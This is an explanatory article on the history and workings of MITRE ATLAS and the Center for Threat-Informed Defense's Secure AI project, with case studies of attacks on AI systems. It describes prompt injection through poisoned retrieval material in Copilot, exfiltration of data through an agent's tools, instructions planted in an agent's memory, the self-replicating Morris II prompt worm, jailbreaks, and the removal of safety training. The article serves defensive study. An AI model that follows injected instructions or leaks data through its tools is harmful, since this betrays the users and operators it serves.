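# MITRE ATLAS and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense

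## How the 2020 Adversarial ML Threat Matrix became ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) is a public catalog of the ways attackers target AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centers for the federal government, maintains the catalog. Security teams use it to learn which attacks have worked against AI elsewhere and to rehearse them against their own systems. The catalog began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE built with Microsoft and 11 other organizations. ("ML" is machine learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from data instead of following hand-written rules.) Since 2024, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research consortium within MITRE, has also contributed material.

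### ATT&CK and the vocabulary of attacks

ATLAS is modeled on ATT&CK, a catalog MITRE released in 2015 of how attackers behave when breaking into ordinary computer systems. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cited a survey by the University of California at Berkeley and the security company McAfee, which found that more than 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security work by October 2020.

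ATT&CK sorts attackers' behavior into tactics and techniques. Tripwire's *MITRE ATT&CK July 2020 Update* (2020) described these as the "what" and the "how" of an attack. A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as getting into a network. A technique is a method for reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of the method. In the matrix, each tactic heads a column that lists its techniques. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks has grown to 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

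ATLAS applies the same scheme to AI. Each of its case studies describes one real attack or research demonstration step by step and matches every step to a tactic and a technique. Its mitigations are security measures that can stop a technique from succeeding.

A tax fraud in Shanghai shows how a case study works. The tax authority's online platform verified users by face recognition through their phone cameras. MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, the data file behind ATLAS, divides the fraud into eight steps. The attackers first bought identity details and high-definition face photos on an online black market, which falls under the tactic Reconnaissance. Four steps of Resource Development followed, in which they assembled what they needed:

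- They registered accounts in the tax system under the victims' identities (the technique Establish Accounts).
- They bought customized low-end phones (Consumer Hardware).
- They obtained altered versions of the Android operating system and a virtual camera app (Software Tools).
- They obtained software that turns a still photo into a video of a blinking face (Adversarial AI Attack Implementations).

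In the sixth step, under the tactic AI Model Access, the attackers played the video to the face recognition service through the virtual camera. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* quoted a Chinese press report in which a suspect said that the phone's real camera never started and the system received the prepared video. In the seventh step, the system accepted the fake face, which ATLAS files under Initial Access with the technique Evade AI Model. In the last step, the attackers sent out fake invoices through the tax system, which falls under Impact as Financial Harm. Much of this is ordinary identity theft and invoice fraud, and only the fifth through seventh steps involve AI. A mitigation would target one of those steps, for instance by checking that the video comes from the phone's camera.

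MITRE's figure for the money involved in this case needs correcting. MITRE (2023) reported "losses of over $77 million" in a fact sheet, and according to the ATLAS case study, the two attackers fraudulently collected $77 million. But the figure Shanghai prosecutors gave, according to the South China Morning Post, was the total amount written on the fake invoices, 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). The tax a buyer can evade with a fake invoice is normally a fraction of that amount, as is the forger's fee. The figure was also added later. Henry Xuef of Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, reported the attack to the project, and the first version of the entry, in MITRE's *added camera hijack case study*, doesn't mention taxes or money and cites no published source.

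The fraud itself is well documented. Yuan (2021), a reporter for a Shanghai newspaper, covered a press conference where prosecutors from the same district described what looks like the same case. The people involved had also helped others get past the face checks in government, security, payment and shopping apps.

Evasion, as in Shanghai, means giving a working model an input that it misjudges. Data poisoning means corrupting the examples a model learns from. Twitter users did this in 2016 to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft had to withdraw it within 24 hours. Model theft means copying a model, often by sending it many queries and training a second model on the answers. A group at UC Berkeley copied commercial translation services this way. Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's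 or operator's. It belongs to a later period, and none of the 11 attacks on MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, an early list from the project, involves it.

### Microsoft's survey and the reasons for a matrix

The idea appeared in print in February 2020, eight months before the matrix. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) reported on interviews they held for Microsoft with the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organizations. All 28 organizations called the security of their AI important, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried about phishing and malware, and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow already resisted such attacks.

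Kumar and colleagues proposed a searchable collection of attacks on machine learning, preferably as an extension of ATT&CK. Researchers who published a new attack would register it there, and security analysts would see it alongside conventional attacks.

When Microsoft announced the matrix on October 22, 2020, it cited the survey's finding that 25 of the 28 organizations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning. The paper's introduction gives the same figure, but its findings give 22 of 25, because three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Adding those three to the 22 gives 25, which may be where the 25 of 28 came from. The paper also has smaller errors, as its tables of organization types and of most-feared attacks each add up to 29 instead of 28.

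The two versions of the result are nearly the same as percentages (89% and 88%), and the sample size matters more. If Microsoft had drawn 25 organizations at random and 22 had said no, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. That would be enough to conclude that most organizations lacked the tools, but not to support a precise figure. But the sample was not random. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged that it left out startups, leaned heavily toward security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and came mostly from the United States and Europe. They also chose organizations with fairly mature machine learning. These organizations may have been better prepared than most, in which case the gap elsewhere was even wider, but the survey data are not enough to establish that.

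There was also no earlier survey to compare Microsoft's interviews with. Grosse (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, described them as the first work in this direction. The interviews are good evidence that a group of security-minded organizations felt unprepared in early 2020. Eidson, in *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*, generalized beyond that group, writing that 89 percent of "organizations" were unequipped without mentioning how few Microsoft had interviewed.

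MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, the project's introductory page, misquoted a forecast by the market research firm Gartner. The forecast, which Microsoft quoted correctly, was that through 2022, 30% of all *AI* cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial samples (inputs built to fool a model). The page gave the figure as 30% of cyberattacks, which is a much larger claim.

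Microsoft also acted because it had seen a notable increase in attacks on commercial machine learning over the previous four years, and because CVE, the public register of software flaws, had its first entry for a machine learning component in 2020. In MITRE's announcement, Mikel Rodriguez, who directed its machine learning research, compared AI with the internet of the late 1980s, when engineers focused on making it work and left security for later. Charles Clancy, the head of MITRE Labs, thought that companies would share details of real attacks only with a neutral party they trusted to protect their privacy, and that MITRE could be that party. Clancy also said that the risks of AI were often overstated and that AI was not typically the first thing an adversary would target.

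### Who built it, and the two design choices

The 11 organizations that joined Microsoft and MITRE were:

- seven companies: Bosch, IBM, NVIDIA, Airbus, PricewaterhouseCoopers, and the security firms Deep Instinct and Two Six Labs;
- the University of Toronto, Cardiff University and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute;
- the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning.

Neither Microsoft nor MITRE announced a formal head of the project, but Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft and Rodriguez of MITRE stand out in the records. MITRE's *Contributors*, an early list, places Kumar, the survey's first author, first among Microsoft's people and Rodriguez first among MITRE's. A draft of the matrix from September 29, 2020, kept in the project's files (MITRE, 2020), gives what appears to be Kumar's Microsoft address as the contact for questions. Rodriguez spoke for MITRE in Microsoft's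 announcement.

The builders wrote for security analysts, the people who watch a company's networks for intruders, and so used the ATT&CK format that analysts already knew. ATLAS still reflects both decisions. Microsoft reasoned that securing machine learning is an information security problem, and that nobody should have to learn a new framework to work on it. The format also suited the attacks Microsoft had observed. Attackers mixed phishing and other conventional methods with attacks on the model, and they stole models mainly as a step toward evading them. In the ProofPoint case, for example, two researchers collected the scores that ProofPoint's email filter left in message headers, trained a copy of the filter on them, studied the copy offline, and then wrote malicious emails that the real filter let through.

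The familiar format could still mislead readers, because a conventional flaw is in a particular piece of software or hardware. On its introductory page, MITRE attributes the weaknesses of machine learning to inherent limits of the algorithms, which suggests that a vendor cannot simply patch these weaknesses.

The second decision was to start the matrix with attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had vetted as effective against production systems, meaning systems in actual use. Academics had been publishing attacks on machine learning since 2004, many of them carried out under laboratory conditions, and analysts had no easy way to tell which ones mattered. New case studies from outsiders also had to concern a commercial system in production.

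A method could be "effective" without criminals already using it. Of the 11 cases on the early list, seven were demonstrations by researchers or by companies' own red teams (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses). Another involved no attack on a model. In that case, a security researcher discovered that the face recognition company Clearview AI had left its source code open to anyone who registered an account. The other three were hostile attacks: Tay, the Shanghai fraud, and a case in which someone flooded the malware-sharing site VirusTotal with altered copies of one ransomware program, causing several security vendors to classify harmless, broken files as ransomware. These three attacks show that the threat was real in 2020 but give little indication of how common it was.

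The page that set out the matrix, also titled *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*, stated that it offered no definitive defenses yet and did not rank risks. A company could look up how an attack worked, but had to decide for itself how likely the attack was and how to respond.

### Version 2.0 and a new name

The project became ATLAS in 2021. Christina Liaghati, the operations manager of MITRE's AI & Autonomy Innovation Center, told Eidson that the matrix "needed a stronger name" if more people were to adopt it. New contributors, including Citadel AI, McAfee and Palo Alto Networks, brought the total to 18 organizations. An interactive website replaced a static chart.

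Eidson dates version 2.0 to spring 2021, while the release log by MITRE (2021), which survives on a mirror of the project's repository, lists the website's official launch in June. Both can be right, because Lily Wong of MITRE announced the name and the site on June 18, a few days before spring ended, according to the change log in Wong (2021), *Update readme.md*. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the history on the ATLAS website, also begins with June 2021.

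ATLAS launched with 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies. MITRE took 14 of the tactics and several of the techniques from the then-current version of ATT&CK. That version had 14 tactics for company networks (MITRE, 2021), so ATLAS included all of them. ATT&CK had far more techniques (185) and sub-techniques (367) than ATLAS.

The two remaining tactics are almost certainly what ATLAS now calls AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. Both date from May 13, 2021, and in the 2025 data they are the only tactics without a counterpart in ATT&CK. Model access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to using a product that contains it, as the Shanghai fraudsters did. Attack staging is preparation aimed at the model, such as training a copy to practice on, poisoning the model or crafting inputs to fool it. The builders described the other stages of an attack on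 AI as the same as those of an attack on any other computer system.

MITRE's AI researchers, Microsoft and their partners created the matrix and its 2021 successor. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense had existed since November 2019, but there is no sign that it took part. MITRE's launch announcement does not mention it, and Eidson credits the AI & Autonomy Innovation Center, which Rodriguez directed by then. In its *2021 Impact Report* (2021), the Center for Threat-Informed Defense said its new work for the following year would concern cloud computing, industrial control technology and malware. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) dates Secure AI, its project to strengthen ATLAS, to 2024. The contributor lists give people's employers but not their departments, so one of the 21 MITRE names might belong to someone who also worked for the Center for Threat-Informed Defense.

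## What the ATLAS team does and what the Center does

Jon Baker, who directed the Center for Threat-Informed Defense ("the Center") until 2025, traced its origin to three meetings with organizations that relied on ATT&CK, wanted it to grow faster and were willing to help (Baker (2025), in *Updates from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense*). He told Federal News Network that the Center was a new model for MITRE, a research center that is privately instead of federally funded and publishes all its results. The Center opened on November 12, 2019. It had 13 founding members, according to MITRE's *2024 Impact Report*, and MeriTalk named the security company AttackIQ, Bank of America, American Express, Siemens and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton among them.

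### What the members pay for

The Center's mission is to advance threat-informed defense, the use of detailed knowledge of how attackers operate to improve defenses. MITRE's *Our Mission* divides this into studying attackers' methods, protecting against them, and testing the protections by imitating real attacks. Defenders often search for traces that an attacker can easily change, such as the address of a server. Changing a method of attack is harder, so a defense aimed at the method should last longer. For example, a bank with a customer chatbot would look up how attackers have manipulated other chatbots, add protections against those methods, and then try the same attacks on its own system.

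The Center has 27 members in three tiers, which MITRE describes on its membership page:

- Research Partners, the top tier, get a seat on the Advisory Council and 16 accounts on the platform where members and MITRE staff work together.
- Research Sponsors, the largest group, get eight accounts.
- Non-Profit Participants join by invitation only and get three accounts.

Founding members hold a council seat whatever their tier. Government bodies cannot join.

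Members propose projects and choose which ones to take part in. According to MITRE's *Get Involved*, they share the cost of those projects on top of their membership dues. The membership page gives no prices. Members' own security staff work on the projects alongside MITRE's, and members see the results a little before the public does. They may also promote the projects they sponsored in joint webinars and podcasts. The Center then publishes every project under an open source license, so non-members get the same material for free. It has published 53 projects so far.

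The Center first belonged to MITRE Engenuity, a foundation that MITRE launched on the same day in 2019 to work with the private sector. It is now part of MITRE itself, though MITRE seems not to have announced the change. In a press release of October 2, 2024, MITRE still named MITRE Engenuity as the Center's operator. MITRE's *Online Privacy Policy* (2025), in force from January 15, 2025, treats the Center as MITRE's own. The move probably happened between those dates, unless the press release reused an outdated description.

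### The ATLAS team before the Center joined

ATLAS belongs to MITRE's AI researchers. Its leader is Christina Liaghati, who explained the change of name in 2021. According to the conference biography *Christina Liaghati*, she also heads MITRE's Trustworthy & Secure AI Department, which has more than 50 scientists and engineers. It is unclear how many of them work on ATLAS. Lily Wong is the software lead, according to Foundry's *Lily Wong*. The team maintains the matrix, website and data files, reviews outside contributions, and publishes releases.

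The ATLAS team had been maintaining ATLAS for three years when the Center's Secure AI project began in June 2024. MITRE's release history on the ATLAS website has 12 entries up to that point, including the launch. In March 2022 the team added the Case Study Builder, an online form for writing up an attack. It also rewrote the descriptions of the tactics and techniques it had borrowed from ATT&CK to address machine learning.

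In early 2023 the ATLAS team released Arsenal and Almanac, two plugins for CALDERA, a MITRE program that imitates attackers on a test network. Microsoft helped build Arsenal. The plugins gave CALDERA working versions of ATLAS techniques and profiles of attackers who target AI, so that security teams could run the attacks themselves. In March the team started a NATO exploratory group on threats to AI systems, which led to a longer-term NATO task group in May 2024. The task group's aims include sharing intelligence about threats, building defenses and holding exercises in which one side attacks AI systems (Liaghati and Baker, 2024).

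Also in 2023, the team published a first draft of the ATLAS mitigations. It worked with companies and universities on the AI Risk Database, a tool for finding weaknesses in publicly available models. Late in the year it released an update on generative AI, again with Microsoft. When the Center joined, the program already had mitigations, testing tools, outside contributors and regular releases.

The funding source for this core work is not public. MITRE names the backers of some other programs. It runs the CVE register on behalf of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and it invites charitable donations for ATT&CK, CALDERA and the Center, among others. It names no comparable source in its descriptions of ATLAS. Federal funding is plausible, given MITRE's main business, but no public document confirms it.

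### Where the two overlap

On paper, the Center brings members, their money, their employees' time and a project manager to Secure AI, and the results go into ATLAS. MITRE's project page, *Secure AI*, describes the work as a collaboration with ATLAS and has a list of "Funding Research Participants". Suneel Sundar, the Center's head of research, promised that the findings would become "structured updates to ATLAS" (Sundar (2025), in *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*).

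The Center had worked this way before. In the Federal News Network interview, Baker described how it helped extend ATT&CK to containers, the self-contained packages in which companies run much of their cloud software. Members first set out their concerns. The Center then asked the wider security community for evidence of real attacks, and the ATT&CK team helped publish the result as part of ATT&CK.

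In practice, the same people often work with both the ATLAS team and the Center. Liaghati and Wong co-wrote *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024), the Center's blog post on the first Secure AI project. Liaghati and Baker also presented that project together. Their slides on its main deliverables carry MITRE Engenuity's copyright notice, and their slides on the NATO group carry MITRE's. The slides on the AI Incident Sharing initiative also carry MITRE's notice, even though the initiative came out of Secure AI.

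The Center's Secure AI project has also changed how the ATLAS team handles submissions and releases, the two jobs that most clearly belonged to that team. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project built new ways to submit material to ATLAS and moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

Credit can also be hard to assign. In February 2026, MITRE published an investigation of attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The report names MITRE ATLAS as the investigator (MITRE, 2026), but in its announcement of the report, the Center thanked its own Secure AI project lead and members of its research team (MITRE, 2026).

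Three days after the date on that report, the Center published its plans for the year, Sundar (2026), in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*. One of its six lines of work is to "evolve" ATLAS together with two of the Center's own tools. These are Attack Flow, which diagrams the sequence of steps in an attack, and the Technique Inference Engine, which predicts what else an attacker has probably done from the techniques that defenders have already spotted. For ATLAS, Sundar planned to:

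- add new threats, along with the data and methods that defenders need to detect them;
- build tools for imitating attacks, analyzing weaknesses and searching for intruders;
- identify how attackers use AI in their own operations.

On its own, this plan could make ATLAS look like one of the Center's products. The two are still separate in funding and publication, because members pay the Center and the results appear in ATLAS. The work itself is much less clearly divided, and both groups have belonged to the same organization since the Center left MITRE Engenuity.

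### From form to published entry

Anyone can propose an entry for ATLAS without joining the Center. MITRE's *March 2022* (2022), the release notes for the Case Study Builder, describes the original procedure. The contributor entered the details of the attack in a web form and matched each step to a technique. The website turned the answers into a data file, which the contributor downloaded and emailed to the ATLAS team. The team reviewed the file and replied with feedback.

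As before, an attack qualified only if it compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system in production or commercial use. Contributors also needed permission to share the information, and MITRE asked them to practice responsible disclosure, which normally means warning a system's owner before publishing its weaknesses. ATLAS published accepted cases in its updates, which came out in March, July and October of 2022, so a case that arrived in April could appear in July at the earliest.

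The procedure changed during the second Secure AI project, which ended with the April 2026 updates. Contributors can now use the new submission system to propose techniques, mitigations and broader changes as well as case studies. Because releases are monthly, an accepted entry can appear within weeks. Cunningham and Dotter do not describe the review, so it is unclear whether the ATLAS team still decides alone or the Center's staff take part.

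The September 2025 release included a case study that an outside user had submitted. A company that wants to report an incident without making it public can instead use the incident sharing site, which passes anonymized reports to a trusted group.

### Zenity's contribution

The same September 2025 release included a much larger contribution from outside the Center. It came from Zenity, which sells security for AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks such as reading files or sending email). Zenity is not on either published list of Secure AI participants. In October 2024, its researchers had launched their own catalog of attacks on generative AI, based on ATLAS.

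Zenity first worked with ATLAS earlier in 2025. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* describes eight new techniques, several sub-techniques and a case study about Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. In the case study, an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details. Without needing to break into anyone's account, the attacker has manipulated the material Copilot draws on, so Copilot replies with the attacker's account number and cites a file that looks genuine. The employee then sends the money to the attacker.

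The September release dealt with AI agents. One new technique, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, covers attacks that get an agent to leak data through its own tools, for instance by sending the data in an email that looks routine. A new sub-technique covers planting instructions in an agent's memory so that they affect later conversations.

Zenity counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques from this collaboration, while MITRE's release notes list 15. The difference is one sub-technique, LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered, which appears only in MITRE's list. The 14 shared entries are seven techniques and seven sub-techniques. ATLAS had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques after the release, so the work with Zenity accounted for one in eight of them.

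Zenity and the release notes describe the work as a collaboration with ATLAS, and neither mentions the Center. A company could therefore influence ATLAS heavily without paying for membership. But the second Secure AI project was under way at the time. Cunningham and Dotter credit it with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques but don't list them, so Zenity's could be included.

### Whether paying members can steer ATLAS

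If the Center's members choose and pay for its projects, ATLAS may come to cover the attacks that worry them and neglect others. This objection is an inference from how the Center works, and no critic appears to have made it about ATLAS in print.

There are some grounds for it. Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 participants, including five banks and four security companies. MITRE's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists 14 members of the Advisory Council, including four from banks and three from security companies. The council's goals include recommending and evaluating new areas of work, according to MITRE Engenuity's *Advisory Council*. Baker has since taken a job at AttackIQ, one of the founding members.

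Members can also have a direct commercial interest in a project. In the *2024 Impact Report*, an Intel vice president called one project "a priority for Intel's commercial product launch". That project matched hardware security features to the ATT&CK techniques they protect against. It was unrelated to ATLAS, but members fund Secure AI under the same model.

Open submissions are the best answer to the objection. A researcher who thinks ATLAS has missed an attack can submit it, and an outsider can add a whole group of techniques, as Zenity did. Free publication also helps, because a member that wanted to exaggerate a threat would have to do so in public, where anyone can check the entries against the attacks they describe.

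Neither safeguard deals well with omissions. Outsiders can see what the Center published but not which proposals its members turned down. Writing up an attack also takes time and expertise, and the companies most willing to do it often have something to sell. Zenity, for example, sells protection against the kinds of attack it helped to add. If ATLAS is biased, the bias is more likely to lie in missing entries than in false ones, because an attack that doesn't threaten a member's business or help a vendor sell a product may take longer to be documented.

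## The first Secure AI project, 2024

The Center launched Secure AI on June 11, 2024, and released the results less than four months later, on October 2. Sundar (2024), in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, called it the Center's most collaborative project to date and gave it four aims:

- create a way for organizations to share AI incidents, and use it to expand ATLAS;
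- add case studies, including attacks on generative AI;
- add mitigations based on documented incidents;
- bring ATLAS's tactics and techniques into line with the current version of ATT&CK.

### The participants and what they supplied

In the release post of September 30, Colter and colleagues named 15 participants:

- from finance, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered and FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share information about threats;
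- the security companies AttackIQ, BlueRock, Cato Networks, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer;
- from technology, telecommunications and consulting, Booz Allen Hamilton, Fujitsu, Intel, Microsoft and Verizon Business;
- the hospital company HCA Healthcare.

MITRE named 16 in its press release two days later, adding the Cloud Security Alliance. That probably explains why Sundar also counted 16 the following year.

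Colter and colleagues credited a few members with specific contributions, including Booz Allen Hamilton, which collected material on membership inference. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In one example, researchers spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 pieces of its training data, some containing personal information. They used membership inference to separate text the model had memorized from text it had made up.

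Standard Chartered helped identify the risk that attackers who can edit a model's internal values will remove its safety training. Verizon contributed the example of Pliny the Prompter, an X user who regularly posts jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Another example came from HiddenLayer, whose researchers had hidden ransomware inside an open-source image recognition model. Intel stressed the value of logging who uses a model and how. CrowdStrike said it had supplied expertise and anonymized information about real attacks, but did not identify the attacks.

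Few of these contributions clearly led to new entries. ATLAS already had techniques for membership inference and jailbreaking, and its new techniques do not include the threats from Standard Chartered and HiddenLayer under those names. Intel's contribution did lead to a new entry, the mitigation AI Telemetry Logging. Members may well have helped with other entries, but Colter and colleagues did not record who worked on which.

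### What entered ATLAS

In their December 2024 presentation, Liaghati and Baker listed four case studies, 11 techniques and five mitigations. Six of the techniques correspond closely to steps in three of the case studies:

| Case study | What happens | Matching techniques |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Package Hallucination | An attacker finds a software package that ChatGPT recommends but that doesn't exist, publishes malware under its name and waits for users to install it. | Discover LLM Hallucinations; Publish Hallucinated Entities; User Execution: Malicious Package |
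| Web-Scale Data Poisoning: Split-View Attack | An attacker buys expired web domains that a training dataset still points to and replaces their content. | Acquire Infrastructure: Domains; Erode Dataset Integrity |
| Morris II Worm | A malicious prompt copies itself from one AI email assistant to another. | LLM Prompt Self-Replication |

The fourth case study is ShadowRay, a series of attacks on AI computing systems. The other five techniques are Discover AI Model Outputs, Publish Poisoned ML Model, Acquire Infrastructure: Physical Countermeasures, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Hardware, and AI Model Inference API Access.

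The five mitigations were:

- Generative AI Guidelines, controls between the user's input and the model that steer its output;
- Generative AI Model Alignment, training a model to follow safety and content policies;
- AI Bill of Materials, a list of the models, datasets and other parts that make up a system;
- AI Telemetry Logging;
- Maintain AI Dataset Provenance, keeping track of where training data came from.

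Colter and colleagues had named only four techniques in the release post. All four are also on the slides, but the post called one of them Erode *Database* Integrity. Its ATLAS name is Erode *Dataset* Integrity, according to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry. CrowdStrike repeated the short list and the wrong name. The release post also listed five mitigations, but with Guardrails for Generative AI (limits on a model's output) in place of dataset provenance.

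The slides are probably the better guide to what ATLAS published. They came later and use the correct name for the dataset technique, and PromptRiskDB lists dataset provenance as an ATLAS mitigation. But some of the 11 techniques may not be new. Liaghati and Baker presented the list as an update to the matrix and did not separate additions from revisions. AI Model Inference API Access, for instance, means sending queries to a model through its interface, which is a basic form of the model access that ATLAS has covered since 2021.

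### How ShadowRay became a case study

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work across a cluster of computers. Its developer, Anyscale, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI as users. According to Oligo Security, which discovered the attacks, researchers reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale in late 2023, and Anyscale fixed four. The fifth was in the Jobs API, through which users send Ray programs to run. The API does not check who sent a program, so anyone who can reach it can run code on the cluster.

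Anyscale disputed that this was a flaw. Ray exists to run its users' code, and the documentation tells them to keep it on a secure network. Oligo pointed out that an official installation guide encouraged a setting that could open the interface to the internet. The CVE register gave the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 but marked it as disputed. Many scanning tools ignore disputed entries, so companies that relied on those tools got no warning.

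The oldest break-in Oligo found dates from September 5, 2023. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in Google's database of flaws in open-source software, gives the publication date as November 28, 12 weeks later. Oligo announced its findings on March 26, 2024, according to the R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. By then the known exploitation had lasted just under seven months, which Oligo and MITRE rounded up to seven, and Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters. It called the campaign the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through a weakness in AI infrastructure.

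The case study has seven steps, which PromptRiskDB's *ShadowRay* reproduces. The last column below compares each step with what Oligo reported.

| Tactic | Step in the case study | Oligo's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scan the internet for open Ray dashboards | Thousands of Ray servers were open to the internet |
| Initial Access | Send a program through the Jobs API | Clusters' job histories contained the attackers' commands |
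| Collection | Gather models and data | Companies' live AI systems were running on the clusters |
| Credential Access | Collect keys and access tokens | Attackers took scrambled passwords; many keys and tokens were within reach |
| Exfiltration | Send out models, credentials and other data | Attackers had opened remote-control connections |
| Initial Access | Use a stolen Hugging Face token to replace the victim's models with malicious ones | Tokens that allowed this were within reach, but Oligo reported no replacement |
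| Impact | Drain accounts and use costly computing power | Attackers were mining cryptocurrency |

The steps therefore differ in how much evidence supports them. The break-in, password theft and mining happened, while replacing models, the step most specific to AI, is something the attackers could have done. The case study's wording reflects this ("could allow the adversary"), but someone who only counts how often each technique appears in ATLAS would miss the difference.

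The ShadowRay case does not seem to have led to a new technique. None of the 11 techniques on the slides matches a step in the case. The closest is Publish Poisoned ML Model, but ATLAS lists the replacement of models under Initial Access, as a technique labeled "Model", which is probably the model version of AI Supply Chain Compromise. The attackers mostly used ordinary methods on machines that happened to run AI.

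ATT&CK could therefore describe the campaign too. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an ATT&CK entry created two months after the project's release, matches the attackers' actions to ten techniques. It covers details missing from the seven ATLAS steps, such as how the attackers gained full control of a machine and disguised their code, while the ATLAS version adds the risk to models and training data.

### The $1 billion estimate

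Colter and colleagues wrote that the cost to users of the hijacked machines and computing time "was estimated at almost $1 billion". The estimate came from Oligo, which wrote that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" could be worth almost a billion dollars, based on the clusters it had seen in the previous few weeks. Oligo was estimating the value of what the attackers may have had access to, rather than victims' losses, which would depend on how much computing power the attackers used, for how long, and what else they stole.

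Oligo did not publish a full calculation, but it noted that renting one of Amazon's most expensive machines could cost $858,480 a year. At that price, $1 billion would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. That number is plausible for hundreds of clusters with many machines each, but many of the machines were probably cheaper, and the attackers did not necessarily control them for a year.

The claim grew as others repeated it. Liaghati and Baker's slides listed an "estimated financial impact over $1 Billion", with a note that the figure would probably be much higher by then. As with the Shanghai tax fraud, the attack was real, but the dollar figure is a poor measure of the damage.

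The attacks continued after the case was published. Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a cluster is open to the internet, and users of Ray 2.52.0 and later can require an access token, but these protections work only if users apply them. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), writing for Oligo in *ShadowRay 2.0*, described new attackers using the same weakness. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers open to the internet, up from a few thousand in the first campaign, though some were decoys set up to attract attackers.

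### Morris II, an attack from the laboratory

Morris II is a worm, meaning a malicious program that spreads by itself, but it consists of a prompt. It targets email assistants that search a user's stored messages for relevant text and give that text to a language model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Liaghati and Baker described it in roughly these steps:

1. The attacker sends an email that contains the malicious prompt.
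2. The assistant stores the email and later retrieves it as background for a reply, without the user doing anything.
3. The model follows the prompt. In the demonstration, this made it leak personal information.
4. The model also copies the prompt into its automatic reply, which carries it into the recipient's email store.

Liaghati and Baker labeled Morris II an exercise and ShadowRay a malicious attack. ShadowRay reached hundreds of clusters but led to no new ATLAS technique, while Morris II, which had no known victims, appears to have led to one, LLM Prompt Self-Replication. Attackers had little reason to invent anything new when Ray clusters were open to anyone, whereas researchers look for methods nobody has described. The number of new techniques is therefore a poor measure of how much the threat has grown. A defender in 2024 had more reason to check for open Ray servers than for email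 worms like Morris II.

### AI Incident Sharing

A public case study requires a victim or researcher who is willing to publish. For incidents without one, the project created AI Incident Sharing, a website that opened in September 2024. The site applied Charles Clancy's idea of MITRE as a neutral party for such reports. MITRE said it drew on two years of incident sharing within the ATLAS community.

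Anyone can submit a report of an attack or an accident. Colter and colleagues listed the kinds of information that can improve defenses: which models or other AI components the incident affected, which system and users it affected, who the attacker was, and how the victim detected the incident. They based the format on STIX 2.1, a machine-readable standard for describing threats. A STIX file can record an attacker, a technique and a target as separate items, along with the connections between them. Security teams already exchange other threat data in STIX, so they can process the reports with existing tools.

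MITRE receives each report under a data sharing agreement and keeps it in a protected database. It can then remove identifying details and pass the report to a group of trusted organizations. An organization that submits a report becomes a candidate for that group, which gives companies a reason to contribute. MITRE also planned to combine the reports into dashboards showing trends, but in December 2024 Liaghati and Baker were still presenting the dashboards as a concept.

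MITRE compared the site to CVE and to ASIAS, its program for sharing aviation safety data. ASIAS seems the closer match, since CVE's list is public. Confidentiality should encourage companies to report incidents they would otherwise keep private, but it also makes errors harder to catch. Anyone can trace the $1 billion figure for ShadowRay back to Oligo's post and see what it meant, but outsiders can't check a confidential report that way, and even the trusted group may not know whom to ask once MITRE has removed the names.

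It is hard to tell how much organizations have used the site. MITRE did not give the number of reports or recipients when it announced the launch. In December 2024, Liaghati and Baker were still looking for organizations to test the submission system and asking what information recipients would want. Sundar made faster incident sharing a goal for 2025, but Cunningham and Dotter did not mention the site or its results when they summarized the next project in May 2026.

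### Keeping up with ATT&CK

The project's last aim was to keep ATLAS current, because the entries it borrowed from ATT&CK can go out of date when MITRE changes ATT&CK. The team therefore converted the ATLAS matrix to STIX 2.1 and combined it with version 15.1 of ATT&CK's data for company networks. Users can open the combined data in the ATLAS Navigator, a web application for marking up the matrix. A company could use it to plot all of ShadowRay on one chart, from the scan for open servers to the risk to its models.

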